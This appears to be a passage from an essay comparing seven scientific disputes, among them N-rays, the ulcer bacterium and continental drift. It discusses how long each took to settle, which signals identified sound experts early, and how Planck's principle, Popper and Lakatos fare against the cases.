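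*Nature* printed a translation of Lummer's explanation in February 1904. The eye has two kinds of light-sensitive cell. Cones work in bright light and fill the centre of the retina, while rods work in dim light and lie around it. A very faint spot is therefore hard to see when looked at directly, and it seems to brighten when the eye moves slightly to one side. Someone who expects a change can easily think the spot itself has brightened. As one would expect from Lummer's explanation, Blondlot later published advice that observers should see the light without looking at it, or they would see nothing.

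The same issue of *Nature* carried a letter from John Butler Burke at the Cavendish Laboratory in Cambridge. Burke had covered half of a phosphorescent screen with lead, which should block the rays, and half with aluminium, which should let them through. He saw no line between the halves. He still thought N-rays were probably real, since Blondlot had measured their wavelength. He also assumed that Blondlot had ruled out self-deception by having other people move the screens while he watched.

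Ramsey and Haseman spent months trying to detect N-rays and once thought they had succeeded. Their spark dimmed when they swung a lead screen in front of it and brightened when they swung the screen away. But when they altered the apparatus, the effect reversed. They found that the weight of the moving screen was tilting the table slightly and disturbing the coil that produced the spark. They also tried photography, to avoid relying on the eye, and found no effect that they could attribute to N-rays. They were tempted to conclude that the French physicists had been misled, but they doubted their own results because they could not believe that men with worldwide reputations would "rush into print" on something so uncertain.

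### Wood's tests at Nancy

Robert Wood, an optics expert at Johns Hopkins University, visited Nancy in September 1904 and described about three hours of demonstrations in a letter to *Nature*. In the first, an aluminium lens supposedly focused N-rays on a spark behind ground glass, and the glass was supposed to dim when a hand blocked the rays. Wood saw no change. His hosts said his eyes were not sensitive enough, so he asked them to call out when he put his own hand in the way. They were never right, and they reported the glass brightening and darkening while his hand was still.

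They also showed Wood photographs in which the spark looked brighter with N-rays than without. He noticed that the spark's brightness varied by about 25 per cent on its own. The experimenter made each pair of pictures from alternating five-second exposures, moving the plate by hand. He knew which picture was which, and could have unintentionally exposed one for slightly longer.

In the next experiment, an aluminium prism was supposed to spread the rays into a spectrum. The observer moved a thin line of phosphorescent paint across it and noted where the line brightened. Wood was already surprised that the observer claimed to find bands less than 0.1 millimetres apart when the rays came through a slit 2 or 3 millimetres wide. In the darkness, Wood removed the prism, but the observer continued to find the bands in the same places. Wood's letter did not name the laboratory or the observer, but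 *September 1904*, a short history from the American Physical Society, says that the observer was Blondlot.

Wood then asked Blondlot and his assistant to tell from the screen whether he had placed the prism with its edge to the left or the right. They were wrong in all three trials, and Wood was told they were tired. Someone guessing at random would get all three wrong one time in eight, so this test alone proved little. Removing the prism gave much better evidence, because Blondlot's own theory said the bands could not appear without it.

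Finally, a steel file held near the eyes was supposed to make a dimly lit clock face easier to see. Wood secretly replaced the file with a wooden block of the same size and shape, and his colleague still saw the clock become clearer. Wood was not part of the N-ray group and had arrived doubtful, so his own failure to see anything might have reflected his expectations. His substitutions avoided this problem by testing the people who said they could see the effect.

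### Blinding, and the end of N-rays

The remedy for this kind of error is blinding, which means keeping the people who make a judgement from knowing which result to expect. Wood ended his letter by proposing a blind test with two screens that looked identical, one containing wet paper, which N-rays supposedly could not penetrate, and the other dry paper. One person would choose a screen for each photograph and record the choice, and another, who did not know the choice, would expose the plate. If N-rays existed, the pictures taken through the dry screen should differ consistently from those taken through the wet one. Wood thought a day's work would be enough.

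A French translation of the letter appeared in October in the *Revue scientifique*, which later proposed a similar test with sealed boxes. According to Bloch, Blondlot refused to do any more experiments in front of independent judges. Some of his supporters said only the "Latin races" had eyes sensitive enough to see N-rays, because fog had weakened English eyes and beer had weakened German ones. This would have explained every failure abroad, but not why observers at Nancy kept seeing the spectrum after Wood had removed the prism.

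Hines cites the historian Mary Jo Nye, who found that the French Academy received only one more paper confirming N-rays in the following years. By 1906 French physicists had stopped discussing the subject. In 1907 the psychologist Henri Piéron published an analysis of the affair, which The Spectator (1907) described as a French admission that British and German critics had been right. Blondlot retired early, in 1909, and still believed in N-rays when he died in 1930. The claim is discredited, and late 1904 is a reasonable date for when most physicists rejected it. Nobody depended on N-rays in medicine or industry, so there is no separate date for a change in practice.

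### Bacteria in the stomach

The dispute about ulcers began at Royal Perth Hospital in Australia. In 1979 Robin Warren, a pathologist, noticed curved bacteria in samples from inflamed stomachs. Barry Marshall, a doctor in training, joined him in 1981. The next year they took samples from 100 patients who had come for a stomach endoscopy. They found the bacteria in 58 of them, including all 13 who had duodenal ulcers.

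At first Marshall and Warren could not grow the bacteria. The laboratory normally threw its culture plates away after two days, but over Easter 1982 staff left some in the incubator longer, and colonies appeared. The species is now called *Helicobacter pylori*. In their 1984 article in *The Lancet*, Marshall and Warren wrote only that the bacteria might be an important factor in causing ulcers, although Marshall was already convinced that they were the main one.

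Doctors had sound reasons to hesitate. They thought stomach acid caused ulcers, and cimetidine, a drug that reduces acid, healed most of them within weeks. Many also believed bacteria could not survive in the stomach for long. In 1954 the American doctor Eddy Palmer examined more than 1,000 stomach samples without finding any such bacteria, although it later emerged that his stain showed them poorly.

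The most serious doubt was whether the bacteria caused the disease. An ulcer or inflammation might come first and make it easier for bacteria to settle, in which case killing them would not cure the patient. The bacteria were also common in people without ulcers, since most infected people never develop one. Unlike Semmelweis's colleagues, doctors already accepted that bacteria could cause disease, but they still needed evidence that these bacteria caused ulcers.

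### What Marshall's self-infection showed

Marshall tried and failed to infect piglets. In 1984, after a colleague checked that Marshall's stomach was healthy, Marshall drank a culture of the bacteria. Within days he was ill, with vomiting and bad breath. A sample taken on the tenth day showed that his stomach was inflamed and contained the bacteria. By the fourteenth day the inflammation had largely gone.

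Marshall's experiment answered the objection that the bacteria could infect only a stomach that was already damaged. They infected his healthy stomach, and inflammation followed. But he did not develop an ulcer, the inflammation had mostly cleared before he took an antibiotic, and he was only one subject. Arthur Morris, a doctor in New Zealand, later infected himself and developed inflammation that lasted for years. His case was better evidence that the infection could become chronic, but it did not show that the infection caused ulcers.

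### The trials of eradication

Ulcers usually came back within a year or so after patients stopped taking cimetidine, which gave doctors an obvious way to test whether bacteria were the underlying cause. Killing the bacteria should prevent most relapses if they were, but make little difference if they only lived in damaged tissue.

Doctors first had to find a treatment that worked, because single antibiotics seldom eliminated the infection. In Perth, Marshall, Warren and colleagues gave 100 patients with duodenal ulcers either cimetidine or a bismuth compound, which acts against the bacteria. Each patient also received either an antibiotic or a placebo. They reported in *The Lancet* in 1988 that 92 per cent of ulcers healed where the bacteria had gone, compared with 61 per cent where they remained. The relapse rates were 21 and 84 per cent respectively.

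These figures compared patients whose bacteria had disappeared with patients whose bacteria had not, and patients were not randomly assigned to these groups. Those who cleared the infection might have differed in other ways, for example by taking their pills more reliably. Bismuth might also protect an ulcer directly, apart from its effect on bacteria.

Later trials dealt with these objections. David Graham and colleagues in Houston randomly assigned patients to the acid-reducing drug ranitidine, either alone or with two antibiotics and bismuth. They reported in 1992 that 12 per cent of duodenal ulcers returned within a year after the combined treatment, compared with 95 per cent after ranitidine alone. For stomach ulcers the figures were 13 and 74 per cent.

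In 1993 a team in Vienna led by Enno Hentschel published a trial that left out bismuth. All 104 patients took ranitidine, and half also took two antibiotics for twelve days. The others took matching dummy pills, and neither the patients nor their doctors knew who was taking which. The bacteria disappeared in 89 per cent of the patients who took antibiotics and 2 per cent of those who took dummy pills.

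| Trial | Comparison | Duodenal ulcers that healed | Duodenal ulcers that returned within a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perth, 1988 | Bacteria gone / bacteria still present | 92% / 61% | 21% / 84% |
| Houston, 1992 | Ranitidine, antibiotics and bismuth / ranitidine alone | – | 12% / 95% |
| Vienna, 1993 | Ranitidine and antibiotics / ranitidine and dummy pills | 92% / 75% | 8% / 86% |

The Vienna patients who took ranitidine with dummy pills healed fairly well, because ranitidine reduces acid and acid plays a part in ulcers. But their ulcers nearly always came back. Drugs such as aspirin and ibuprofen can also cause ulcers without infection, so the trials did not show that every ulcer is bacterial.

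Gastroenterology was already an established science in the 1980s. Its specialists could look at an ulcer and agree on whether it had healed. They had already used randomised trials to test acid-reducing drugs, so a doctor who disliked the bacterial theory had no good reason to reject the same kind of trial when it favoured antibiotics. Unlike in the slower disputes, both sides already accepted the method used to test the unwelcome claim.

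An earlier doctor had the right treatment without that kind of evidence. From 1958 John Lykoudis, a general practitioner in Greece, treated ulcers with a mixture of antibiotics and said it had helped thousands of patients, but he ran no controlled trial. A medical journal rejected his paper, and a disciplinary committee fined him. Many ulcers heal for a time without treatment, so other doctors could not tell from his reports whether the antibiotics had worked.

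### Whether the profession ridiculed them

Some colleagues dismissed Warren and Marshall. An Australian society of gastroenterologists turned down Marshall's proposed talk in 1983, and he later recalled that everyone had been against him. The popular version of the story goes further and says the medical profession laughed at the two men until Marshall drank the bacteria and proved everyone wrong.

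But *The Lancet* published letters from both men that year and their full article the next. Bacteriologists were interested when Marshall spoke at a conference in Brussels in 1983, and by 1985 researchers in several countries had found the same organism in inflamed stomachs. Kimball Atwood, an American doctor, was broadly right when he argued in *Skeptical Inquirer* in 2004 that the profession had accepted the claim about as fast as the evidence allowed. Studies that followed patients for a year and found large differences in relapse rates appeared in 1987 and 1988, and trials that answered the main objections to those studies appeared in 1992 and 1993.

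In February 1994, a US National Institutes of Health conference concluded that patients with ulcers and *H. pylori* should receive antibiotics as well as acid-reducing drugs, whether the ulcer was new or had returned. This is a reasonable date to mark acceptance, twelve years after the Perth study, although many specialists had changed their minds earlier. Marshall and Warren won the Nobel Prize for their discovery in 2005.

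Prescribing changed more slowly. The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) reported that in 1995 about 75 per cent of American ulcer patients were still treated mainly with acid-reducing drugs, and only 5 per cent received antibiotics. In 1996 the United States approved the first drug combinations specifically for treating the infection, and in 1997 the CDC began a campaign to tell doctors and patients that most ulcers could be cured. The late 1990s are therefore a reasonable date for the change in practice.

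## How long the sorting took and what set its pace

Ulcer specialists changed their minds in a little over a decade, and only the N-ray dispute ended sooner. The other five disputes took between 28 and 80 years, counting from the first public claim.

| Dispute | First public claim | First strong support or criticism | Settling evidence | Acceptance date | Practice date | Years, claim to acceptance | Years, acceptance to practice |
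|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Childbed fever | 1847 | Hebra in support, 1847; Paris editorial against, 1850 | Pasteur's streptococci, 1879 | About 1880 | 1880s | 33 | 0–10 |
| Continental drift | 1912 | Attacks by German-speaking geologists, by 1920 | Magnetic stripes and earthquakes, 1966–67 | 1968 | None | 56 | – |
| Psychoanalysis | 1900 | International association, 1910; Eysenck against, 1952 | No single result; controlled trials from the 1960s | About 1980 | About 1980 (diagnosis) | 80 | About 0 |
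| Inherited "feeblemindedness" | About 1910 | Heron against, 1913 | Penrose's survey, 1938 | 1938 | 1960s and 1970s | 28 | 22–41 |
| Neural networks | 1958 | Minsky and Papert against, 1969 | ImageNet contest, 2012 | 2014 (computer vision) | 1990s for cheques; after 2012 for most uses | 56 | No single figure |
| N-rays | March 1903 | Lummer against, November 1903 | Wood's tests, September 1904 | Late 1904 | None | 1.5 | – |
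| Ulcer bacterium | 1983 | Confirmed in several countries by 1985 | Trials of 1992 and 1993 | 1994 | Late 1990s | 11 | 2–5 |

### How the choice of dates changes the numbers

Psychoanalysis fits the table worst, because the verdict on it was split. The 80 years run until analysts lost the leadership of American psychiatry. But the dispute over whether treatment helps patients lasted well over a century, and the trials that support the treatment's modern descendants are mostly recent.

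For continental drift, the length of the dispute depends more on the start date chosen than on the end date. The physicist James Trefil writes that once new data arrived in the mid-1960s, geologists gave up the fixed Earth in less than five years. *What kind of revolution occurred in geology* describes the change as almost literally overnight. Both descriptions refer to how fast geologists responded to good evidence, while the 56 years in the table are how long the question stayed open. Someone who had to choose between the two sides in 1925 would have cared about the longer period. The end date is also uncertain. EGU quotes a former student who recalls that neither the University of Bern nor his own university in Zürich taught a course on plate tectonics in the late 1960s, and Oreskes says the theory had become the unifying theory of the earth sciences by the early 1970s.

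For neural networks, the last two dates are in the reverse of the usual order, because banks adopted the networks before most vision researchers did. The acceptance date of 2014 covers only one specialty. Bao, Lu and Li (2025), in *Persistence Paradox in Dynamic Science*, compared the topics of papers at two long-established machine-learning conferences with those at a new conference devoted to deep learning, the use of networks with many layers. The topics grew more alike throughout 2013 to 2022, so machine learning as a whole moved to deep learning more gradually than the vision contest suggests. Counting from the 1986 paper on backpropagation would reduce the 56 years to 28.

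Two other disputes in the table become shorter if private or expert opinion counts as acceptance. Späth said in 1864 that nearly all obstetricians privately agreed with Semmelweis, which would make that dispute 17 years long. Jennings declared the recessive theory of feeblemindedness dead in 1924, after about 14 years. That is only slightly longer than the ulcer dispute, which lasted 12 years if counted from the Perth study of 1982. Only the N-ray dispute differs clearly in length from the others under every reasonable set of dates.

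### Whether anyone could make the decisive measurement

In six of the seven rows, the field accepted the claim within about two years of the decisive evidence. This pattern is partly circular, because historians call evidence decisive when the field accepted the claim soon after the evidence appeared. It therefore gives only limited support to the idea that disputes last until someone makes the right measurement and then end quickly. A fairer test is to find when researchers could first have made the measurement, whether or not they did.

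By that test, the explanation works well for continental drift and neural networks. Nobody could have matched magnetic stripes to dated reversals in 1912 or trained the winning ImageNet network in 1969. Physics Today's *Kissed by a prince* (2015) describes a similar pattern on a smaller scale, in physics papers that drew little attention for decades until an advance in experimental technique renewed interest in them. The explanation also fits the two quick disputes, in which the equipment was already in the laboratory or clinic.

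It fails for feeblemindedness. Heron needed only the published tables to find the contradictions in 1913, and Koller had already shown in 1895 how to compare patients' families with healthy people's. Psychoanalysts could have compared treated and untreated patients long before most of them wanted to. Childbed fever is a mixed case, because the comparison between the two clinics was available by 1849 but the means to grow and identify the bacteria came about thirty years later.

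### Whether an intervention could test the claim

An intervention test can speed up the sorting because it replaces an argument about causes with an observable result. It did so for N-rays, where Wood removed the prism, and for ulcers, where doctors removed the bacteria. But Semmelweis had such a test in the first year of a dispute that took 33 years. Geologists could not intervene at all, yet they settled their dispute within a few years of getting the right observations. Wilson's theory gave them a test that was nearly as good, because it predicted which way the rock would slip in earthquakes that nobody had yet analysed for this purpose.

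An intervention helps most when its result can distinguish between rival explanations. Semmelweis's critics could blame natural variation because he had no second set of wards in which to repeat the change under conditions both sides accepted. The ulcer trials, by contrast, had a comparison group from the start. In psychoanalysis, even a successful treatment could not test the theory of repression.

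### Whether the field agreed on methods

Agreement on methods fits more of the cases in the table than either earlier explanation. In the N-ray, ulcer and ImageNet tests, both sides had accepted the method before they saw the results. The slower disputes lacked such agreement for most of their course. Psychoanalysts trusted case histories that their critics rejected, and obstetricians in 1848 had no shared rule for how large a fall in deaths would rule out chance.

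Agreement can also slow a field down, as the dispute over continental drift shows. American geologists agreed on method, and Oreskes argues that this was much of the reason the dispute lasted so long. They associated their habit of weighing several hypotheses with democracy, and Wegener's single theory seemed autocratic to them. Their rule of interpreting the past by the present had kept biblical explanations out of geology, so they were reluctant to loosen it. Oreskes concludes that scientists judge theories partly by standards they formed in earlier disputes, and that geologists had to relax these standards before the debate could reopen. The pace therefore depends on whether both sides accept a method that can test the claim in question. A general code of good practice may make such a test harder to accept.

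Cause and effect are also hard to separate, since fields sometimes adopt a method because it has just settled an argument. American psychiatrists came to accept controlled trials in the same years that psychoanalysts lost their authority, and either change may have driven the other.

### Whether money, law or identity depended on the answer

Practical stakes explain the delay between acceptance and changes in practice better than they explain the time to acceptance. Eugenics has the longest such delay in the table, where legislatures had written the claim into law and set up boards to apply it. Doctors changed their ulcer prescriptions within a few years, since no law required them to keep prescribing the old drugs.

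Stakes explain much less of how long specialists took to agree. Almost nothing in medicine, law or engineering depended on whether continents moved, yet geologists argued about it for 56 years. Professional identity may have mattered there, if Oreskes is right about American ideals of science, but it is easy to find in any long dispute in hindsight. Physicists at Nancy had a lot of pride invested in N-rays, yet that dispute took eighteen months. However, the scientists who ended it were mostly outside France and had no such investment, so it may have mattered more that the stakes were concentrated in one group than that they were high.

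### What seven cases can support

The best combined explanation is that a dispute ends quickly when researchers already have a test that can distinguish between the rival views and that both sides accept as the right kind of test. The disputes over N-rays and ulcers met both conditions from the start or soon afterwards. Each of the other five disputes lacked at least one for decades.

This is a plausible reading of the table, but seven cases cannot establish it. Four yes-or-no explanations can combine in sixteen ways, which is more than twice the number of cases. Chance agreement is also easy. Suppose that an irrelevant feature happens to be present in exactly two of the seven disputes. There are 21 possible pairs, so it has a 1 in 21 chance of picking out the two quick ones. If someone tries four unrelated features of this kind, the chance that at least one matches perfectly is:

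1 − (20 ÷ 21)⁴ ≈ 0.18, or 18 per cent

The real risk is higher, because anyone scoring the cases already knows how long each one lasted. N-rays and ulcers were included because they were quick, so the share of quick disputes here can't be used to estimate the share in science generally. For the same reason, the average of the seven durations, 38 years, is useless as a forecast. The table is more useful for refuting simple rules, since one clear counterexample is enough. The Semmelweis case, for example, shows that an intervention test does not guarantee a quick settlement.

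### Planck's principle

The physicist Max Planck gave a gloomier explanation for the pace. He wrote that a new scientific truth triumphs because its opponents "eventually die" and a new generation grows up with it, not because it convinces those opponents. People often shorten this to "science advances one funeral at a time."

The slow disputes lasted long enough for the original opponents to die off. A geologist who was 30 when Wegener first lectured would have been 86 in 1968. But opinion finally changed too fast for deaths to explain it. If careers last 40 years and ages are evenly spread, about one scientist in eight leaves the field in any five-year period. Most of the geologists who accepted plate tectonics in the late 1960s must therefore have been working before the new evidence arrived. Some disputes were also settled while holdouts were still alive. Jeffreys continued to reject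 drift for two decades after his colleagues had accepted it, and Blondlot continued to believe in N-rays for 26 years after Wood's visit.

David Hull, Peter Tessner and Arthur Diamond made the first well-known test of the principle in 1978, using the reception of Darwin's theory of evolution. Hektoen International reports that they tracked the written opinions of 78 scientists from 1859, when *On the Origin of Species* appeared, to 1869, and found that age had no influence on acceptance. Other summaries call age a minor factor, or report that those who rejected the theory were about ten years older than those who accepted it. These accounts conflict less than they seem to. If a quarter of the scientists rejected the theory and ages within each group had a standard deviation of 12 years, a ten-year gap between the groups would account for only about 12 per cent of the variation in who accepted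 it. Older scientists would be somewhat more likely to resist, but age would be a poor guide to any one scientist's opinion. The method leaves out scientists who never wrote down their opinion, who may have been the least committed.

Peter Messeri's 1988 study found that older geologists adopted plate tectonics sooner than younger ones, the opposite of what Planck predicted. Bao and colleagues suggest that senior researchers may have had broader experience or risked less by changing direction late in a career. Opinion surveys, such as the one Matthew Nitecki and colleagues published in 1978, also measure acceptance, but geologists may misremember when they changed their views.

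### What happens after a star scientist dies

These studies compare old and young scientists. Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin (2019), in *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?*, came closer to observing what happens when an opponent dies. From a list of 12,935 elite life scientists, they identified 452 who died between 1975 and 2003, at a median age of 61, while still active in research. They used the wording and subject keywords of papers to define 3,076 narrow subfields in which these 452 had worked, and compared them with 31,142 similar subfields whose elite scientists were still alive.

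After a star's death, the number of papers by the star's former collaborators fell by 20.7 per cent relative to the comparison subfields, and the number by everyone else rose by 8.6 per cent. Collaborators had written only about 11 per cent of the papers beforehand, so total output rose by about 5 per cent, which could be due to chance. The increase among non-collaborators was greatest for highly cited work, with a rise of about 38 per cent in papers in the top 1 per cent by citations and no clear change in the least-cited quarter.

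Most of the new authors came from outside the subfield and had not been the star's direct rivals. They worked on the subfield's main topics but drew on different and more recent literature. Few of the stars had formal control over who entered. Only three of the 452 sat on a federal grant panel in the five years before they died, and another three edited journals. Azoulay and colleagues think outsiders were reluctant to challenge a leading figure. The increase was larger in subfields that had lost a more eminent star, which is consistent with this explanation, but those comparisons show only a correlation.

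The study is good evidence that a dominant scientist can affect which research others attempt. It gives less support to Planck's claim about truth, because the newcomers' papers did not generally overturn what the subfield believed, and nobody checked whether the dead scientists had opposed the newcomers' ideas. It also concerns ordinary research in an established science. Azoulay and colleagues note that tests have found little evidence that established scientists are slower to accept major changes of theory.

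The neural-network dispute suggests that a field can change direction before its leaders die. Bao and colleagues followed 5,359 researchers who had published at either of the two older conferences between 2003 and 2012. They scored how closely each researcher's new papers resembled their earlier ones, from 0 to 100. Successful researchers and those in established teams changed more slowly. Before 2013, similarity to past work had no clear relationship with citations. Afterwards, a score 10 points higher was associated with a citation rank about 1.8 percentile points lower, but also with about 0.3 more papers a year. The effect on citations is small, and citations partly measure fashion.

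Age may still affect what scientists read. *The effects of aging of scientists on their publication and citation patterns* (2008) reports that from the age of 41 professors cite steadily older literature. In 2026 Cui and colleagues argued that when the United States ended mandatory retirement in 1994, its scientists shifted towards older references compared with British scientists. *The disruption index does not measure scientific innovation* (2026) objects that references have been getting older for a century, and that the database Cui and colleagues used omits many older works, which makes references in earlier decades look too recent. Even if Cui and colleagues are right, a shift towards older references would not show that scientists were rejecting new ideas.

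### Papers recognised decades later

Some ideas take a long time to be recognized even though no one opposes them. Researchers call a paper a "sleeping beauty" if others ignore it for years and then suddenly begin to cite it. Ke, Ferrara and colleagues (2015), in *Defining and Identifying Sleeping Beauties in Science*, looked for such papers among 22 million publications. They drew a straight line from a paper's citations in its first year to those in its most-cited year, and measured how far the actual count fell below the line in each year between. They divided each shortfall by that year's citations, or by 1 if there were none, and added up the results.

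A paper whose citations rise steadily scores 0 for delayed recognition. One that receives no citations until its tenth year, when it receives 20, scores 90, which is in the top 1 per cent. If the same 20 citations come after fifty years, it scores 490, which is in the top 1,000. The highest score, 11,600, belongs to a 1906 chemistry paper that researchers began to cite heavily in 2002. A 1901 paper by Karl Pearson, the eugenicist whose laboratory criticised Davenport, was neglected for 101 years. Even a 1935 paper on quantum mechanics by Albert Einstein and two colleagues was neglected for 59.

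Ke and colleagues found no natural boundary between sleeping beauties and ordinary papers, and concluded that delayed recognition is not exceptional. They also found that about 80 per cent of the top 1,000 sleeping beauties received at least three-quarters of their citations from other disciplines. Many of these papers probably drew little attention until someone in another field needed them, which is a different kind of delay from the one Planck described.

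Any given paper is still unlikely to succeed after long neglect. *Sleeping Beauties in Medical Research* (2019) searched about 7.2 million publications and estimated that about 1 in 1,000 papers with few or no citations in their first five years would become sleeping beauties. An earlier estimate, cited in *Identifying "hot papers" and papers with "delayed recognition" in large-scale datasets*, was 1.3 in 10,000, but it used a different definition. Filippo Radicchi, one of Ke's co-authors, told Nature (2015) that he would expect a ten-year-old paper without citations to remain uncited forever.

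These rates apply to neglected papers and cannot be applied to disputed claims. Wegener's critics discussed his work at length, so a search for papers that were ignored and then suddenly drew attention could easily miss his. Estimating how often rejected claims turn out to be right would require a list of rejected claims that included the forgotten failures, which histories of science seldom record.

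## Which signals would have identified the sound experts early

People who lived through the seven disputes had no such list either, and had to judge by what they could see. The grid below places an observer about ten years after each first public claim and shows which way twelve signals then pointed. The N-ray observer stands at the end of 1903, nine months after Blondlot's announcement, because ten years would be far too late. Each observer knows only what was public at the time. In 1857, for example, an observer could read Wieger's yearly figures for the Vienna clinics but not Semmelweis's book.

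"Right" means the signal favoured the side that later prevailed, and "wrong" means it favoured the other side. Heron's attack on the American pedigrees scores "right" because it counted against a claim that turned out to be false. A dash means the signal was absent, mixed or not yet available. The lack of a mechanism, credentials or allies counts against a claim in the grid because contemporaries counted it that way. The scores for childbed fever refer to the claim that handwashing prevents most cases, and those for psychoanalysis to the claim that repressed sexual conflict causes neuroses.

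| Signal | Childbed fever, 1857 | Drift, 1922 | Psychoanalysis, 1910 | "Feeblemindedness", 1920 | Neural networks, 1968 | N-rays, end of 1903 | Ulcers, 1993 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intervention tests | Right | – | – | – | – | – | Right |
| Novel predictions | Right | Wrong | – | Right | – | Wrong | Right |
| Independent convergence | Right | Right | – | – | – | – | Right |
| Treatment of counterexamples | Wrong | – | Right | Right | Right | – | Right |
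| Raw data that survive a critic's inspection | Right | – | – | Right | Right | Right | Right |
| Criticism from sympathetic insiders | – | – | – | Right | – | – | – |
| Known mechanism | Wrong | Wrong | Wrong | Wrong | Wrong | – | – |
| Credentials | – | Wrong | – | Wrong | – | Wrong | – |
| Peer endorsement | Wrong | Wrong | – | Wrong | Wrong | – | Right |
| Institutional growth | – | – | Wrong | Wrong | Wrong | – | – |
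| Confidence | – | – | Wrong | Wrong | – | Wrong | – |
| Being persecuted | Right | – | – | – | – | – | – |

Just over half the cells are dashes, so an observer who relied on a single signal would usually have learned nothing. The top six rows, which concern evidence and how people handled it, contain 18 right scores and 3 wrong ones. The bottom six contain 2 right and 18 wrong. The contrast is this sharp partly because of which cases were chosen and because the scorer knew how they ended.

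### Why standing favoured the eugenicists

In 1920 Davenport and Goddard had the advantage in credentials, endorsements, institutional support and confidence. Davenport had even been trained in the statistical methods his critics accused him of neglecting. Allen notes that he had spent part of 1899 and 1900 in London learning them from Galton and Pearson, had helped edit their journal and had written a handbook on the methods. But he made little use of them in his work on eugenics, so his training, though evidence of his ability, did not show how carefully he had done that work.

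His critics also had standing. Pearson was a Fellow of the Royal Society and held a chair of eugenics in London. In 1914 he followed Heron's paper with two more attacks, one written with J. A. Jaederholm. The same year A. M. Carr-Saunders published a long critique, arguing that nobody could fully separate the effects of heredity and environment in any one person.

An observer could have learned more from the critics' motives than from their titles. Pearson and Heron pointed out faults in eugenics even though they wanted it to succeed and so had a reason to overlook them. Criticism from people who want a field to succeed is valuable but rare, and the grid has only one clear example.

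### Why a missing mechanism misled

The lack of a mechanism counted against handwashing, drift and neural networks, all of which were vindicated. Drift also seemed to conflict with the accepted view that the Earth's interior is solid. *Philosophical Interpretations of the Plate Tectonics Revolution* reviews the work of the historian Rachel Laudan, who pointed out that isostasy conflicted with that view too, yet geologists accepted isostasy because the evidence for it was overwhelming. They later accepted plate tectonics while still unsure what force moved the plates. On Laudan's account, geologists required more evidence for a theory that lacked a mechanism, but they would accept it if the evidence was strong enough.

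Ready-made mechanisms also misled people. Freud could explain how a forbidden wish became a symptom, and Davenport could invoke Mendel's laws, which were correct for peas and for many human traits. In both cases the explanation made the claim easier to believe before anyone had established that the effect it explained was real.

A true claim with a good mechanism usually wins acceptance without a famous dispute, so it would not appear in a grid like this one. The grid therefore does not show that observers should distrust claims that come with a mechanism.

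### Failed numbers and rescued theories

Wegener's numbers would have led a careful observer, who could already see that his date for the opening of the North Atlantic was wrong, to doubt a correct theory. A more trusting observer might have accepted his Greenland figures and backed the theory because of a bad measurement. Both would have done better to ask which part of the theory the numbers tested. The numbers tested the speed and date of the movement, whereas the matching ice deposits supported the claim that the continents had moved at all.

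Semmelweis explained away counterexamples as self-infection, which would also have misled an observer, but his opponents explained away evidence in much the same way. Scholl cites Eduard Lumpe, who had worked at the same hospital and later criticised Semmelweis. In 1845 Lumpe wrote that the first clinic's death rate was sometimes four or five times the second's. The difference seemed to rule out the weather as the cause, since both clinics shared it, but Lumpe concluded that something in the first clinic's air must be adding to the weather's effect.

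Such rescues are common in science. According to the teaching slides *Henry Frankel*, the philosopher Henry Frankel compared several ideas about theory choice with the drift dispute. He found many cases in which scientists removed a counterexample, mostly by arguing that their rivals' data were unreliable, but few in which a theory solved a problem it had not been designed to solve.

An observer therefore learns little from the fact that an expert has explained away a difficulty, and can learn more by asking whether the explanation led to anything others could check. The outbreak of October 1847 led Semmelweis to a new rule about washing and a result to look for, but his idea of self-infection led him to neither.

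### Falsifiability and Lakatos's test

Davenport and Goddard's theory met Popper's standard of falsifiability more clearly than most. The claim that N-rays existed was testable too, and Wegener had named a crucial measurement in advance. Two of these three claims were false, and Wegener's, which was true, failed the test he preferred. This does not refute Popper, who meant to separate science from non-science, not truth from error. But an observer who trusted experts because their claims were falsifiable would often have trusted the wrong ones.

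Imre Lakatos (1973) objected in *Science and Pseudoscience*, a BBC radio talk, that scientists do not usually abandon a theory merely because some facts contradict it. He proposed judging a whole research programme, a series of theories that share a "hard core" of central claims. When a prediction fails, researchers keep the core and change the surrounding assumptions, which Lakatos called the protective belt. Newton's followers, for instance, could explain a planet's odd path by supposing that an unseen planet was pulling on it.

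The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imre Lakatos* gives Lakatos's two conditions for a "progressive" research programme. Each new theory must predict facts that neither its predecessor nor its rivals would lead anyone to expect, and some of those predictions must come true. A programme is "degenerating" if it makes no such predictions or if they keep failing. In Lakatos's favourite example of success, Edmond Halley used Newton's theory to predict the return of a comet, which reappeared after Halley and Newton had died.

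This test works well for the ulcer and feeblemindedness cases in the grid. Antibiotics prevented ulcer relapses, which the acid theory gave doctors no reason to expect. Davenport was still extending his theory to new traits in 1919, but he fitted each extension to family histories he already had.

Lakatos's test fails for continental drift in 1922, when Wegener's boldest predictions were going badly, and for N-rays at the end of 1903. Blondlot was then reporting one unexpected property of the rays after another, and some other physicists said they could see the effects too, so by Lakatos's standard his programme seemed to be progressing quickly.

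Lakatos expected his method to produce some early mistakes. He said it did not offer "instant rationality" and that a new programme might need decades before its predictions succeeded. A degenerating programme could also recover, as neural networks did in the 1980s. This makes his theory more accurate as history but less useful to someone who has to choose between programmes after only ten years.

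Philosophers also disagree about what counts as novel. Frankel called a fact novel if supporters of the same programme had not already used a similar fact to solve the same problem. Richard Nunan replied that a fact is novel if no rival programme could already explain it. According to *Philosophical Interpretations of the Plate Tectonics Revolution*, Nunan showed that even Wegener's original evidence was novel by Frankel's definition. By Nunan's own definition, some of the evidence from the 1950s was novel, yet most geologists did not change their minds until 1966. An observer using Lakatos's test could therefore have backed drift in 1915, in the 1950s or in 1966, depending on the definition.

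Rachel Laudan and Larry Laudan, a philosopher of science, argued in 1989 that the delay occurs because scientists differ in how much evidence they require, and the strictest wait for a novel prediction to come true. On their account, a field reaches consensus when a theory satisfies even these scientists. If they are right, a successful novel prediction is a reliable signal, but it often comes only shortly before general agreement.

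### Laudan's objection to a single criterion

Larry Laudan (1983), in *The Demise of the Demarcation Problem*, had already denied that any single criterion could separate science from everything else. He argued that the activities people call scientific are too varied, and that falsifiability would count a crank's claims as scientific if they were specific enough to be proved false. He thought people should ask whether the evidence supports a claim rather than whether the claim is scientific.

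The grid supports him on both points. No signal was right in all seven disputes, and the best was right in five. Judging one claim at a time also helps, because Semmelweis and Wegener were each right about one important claim and wrong about others.

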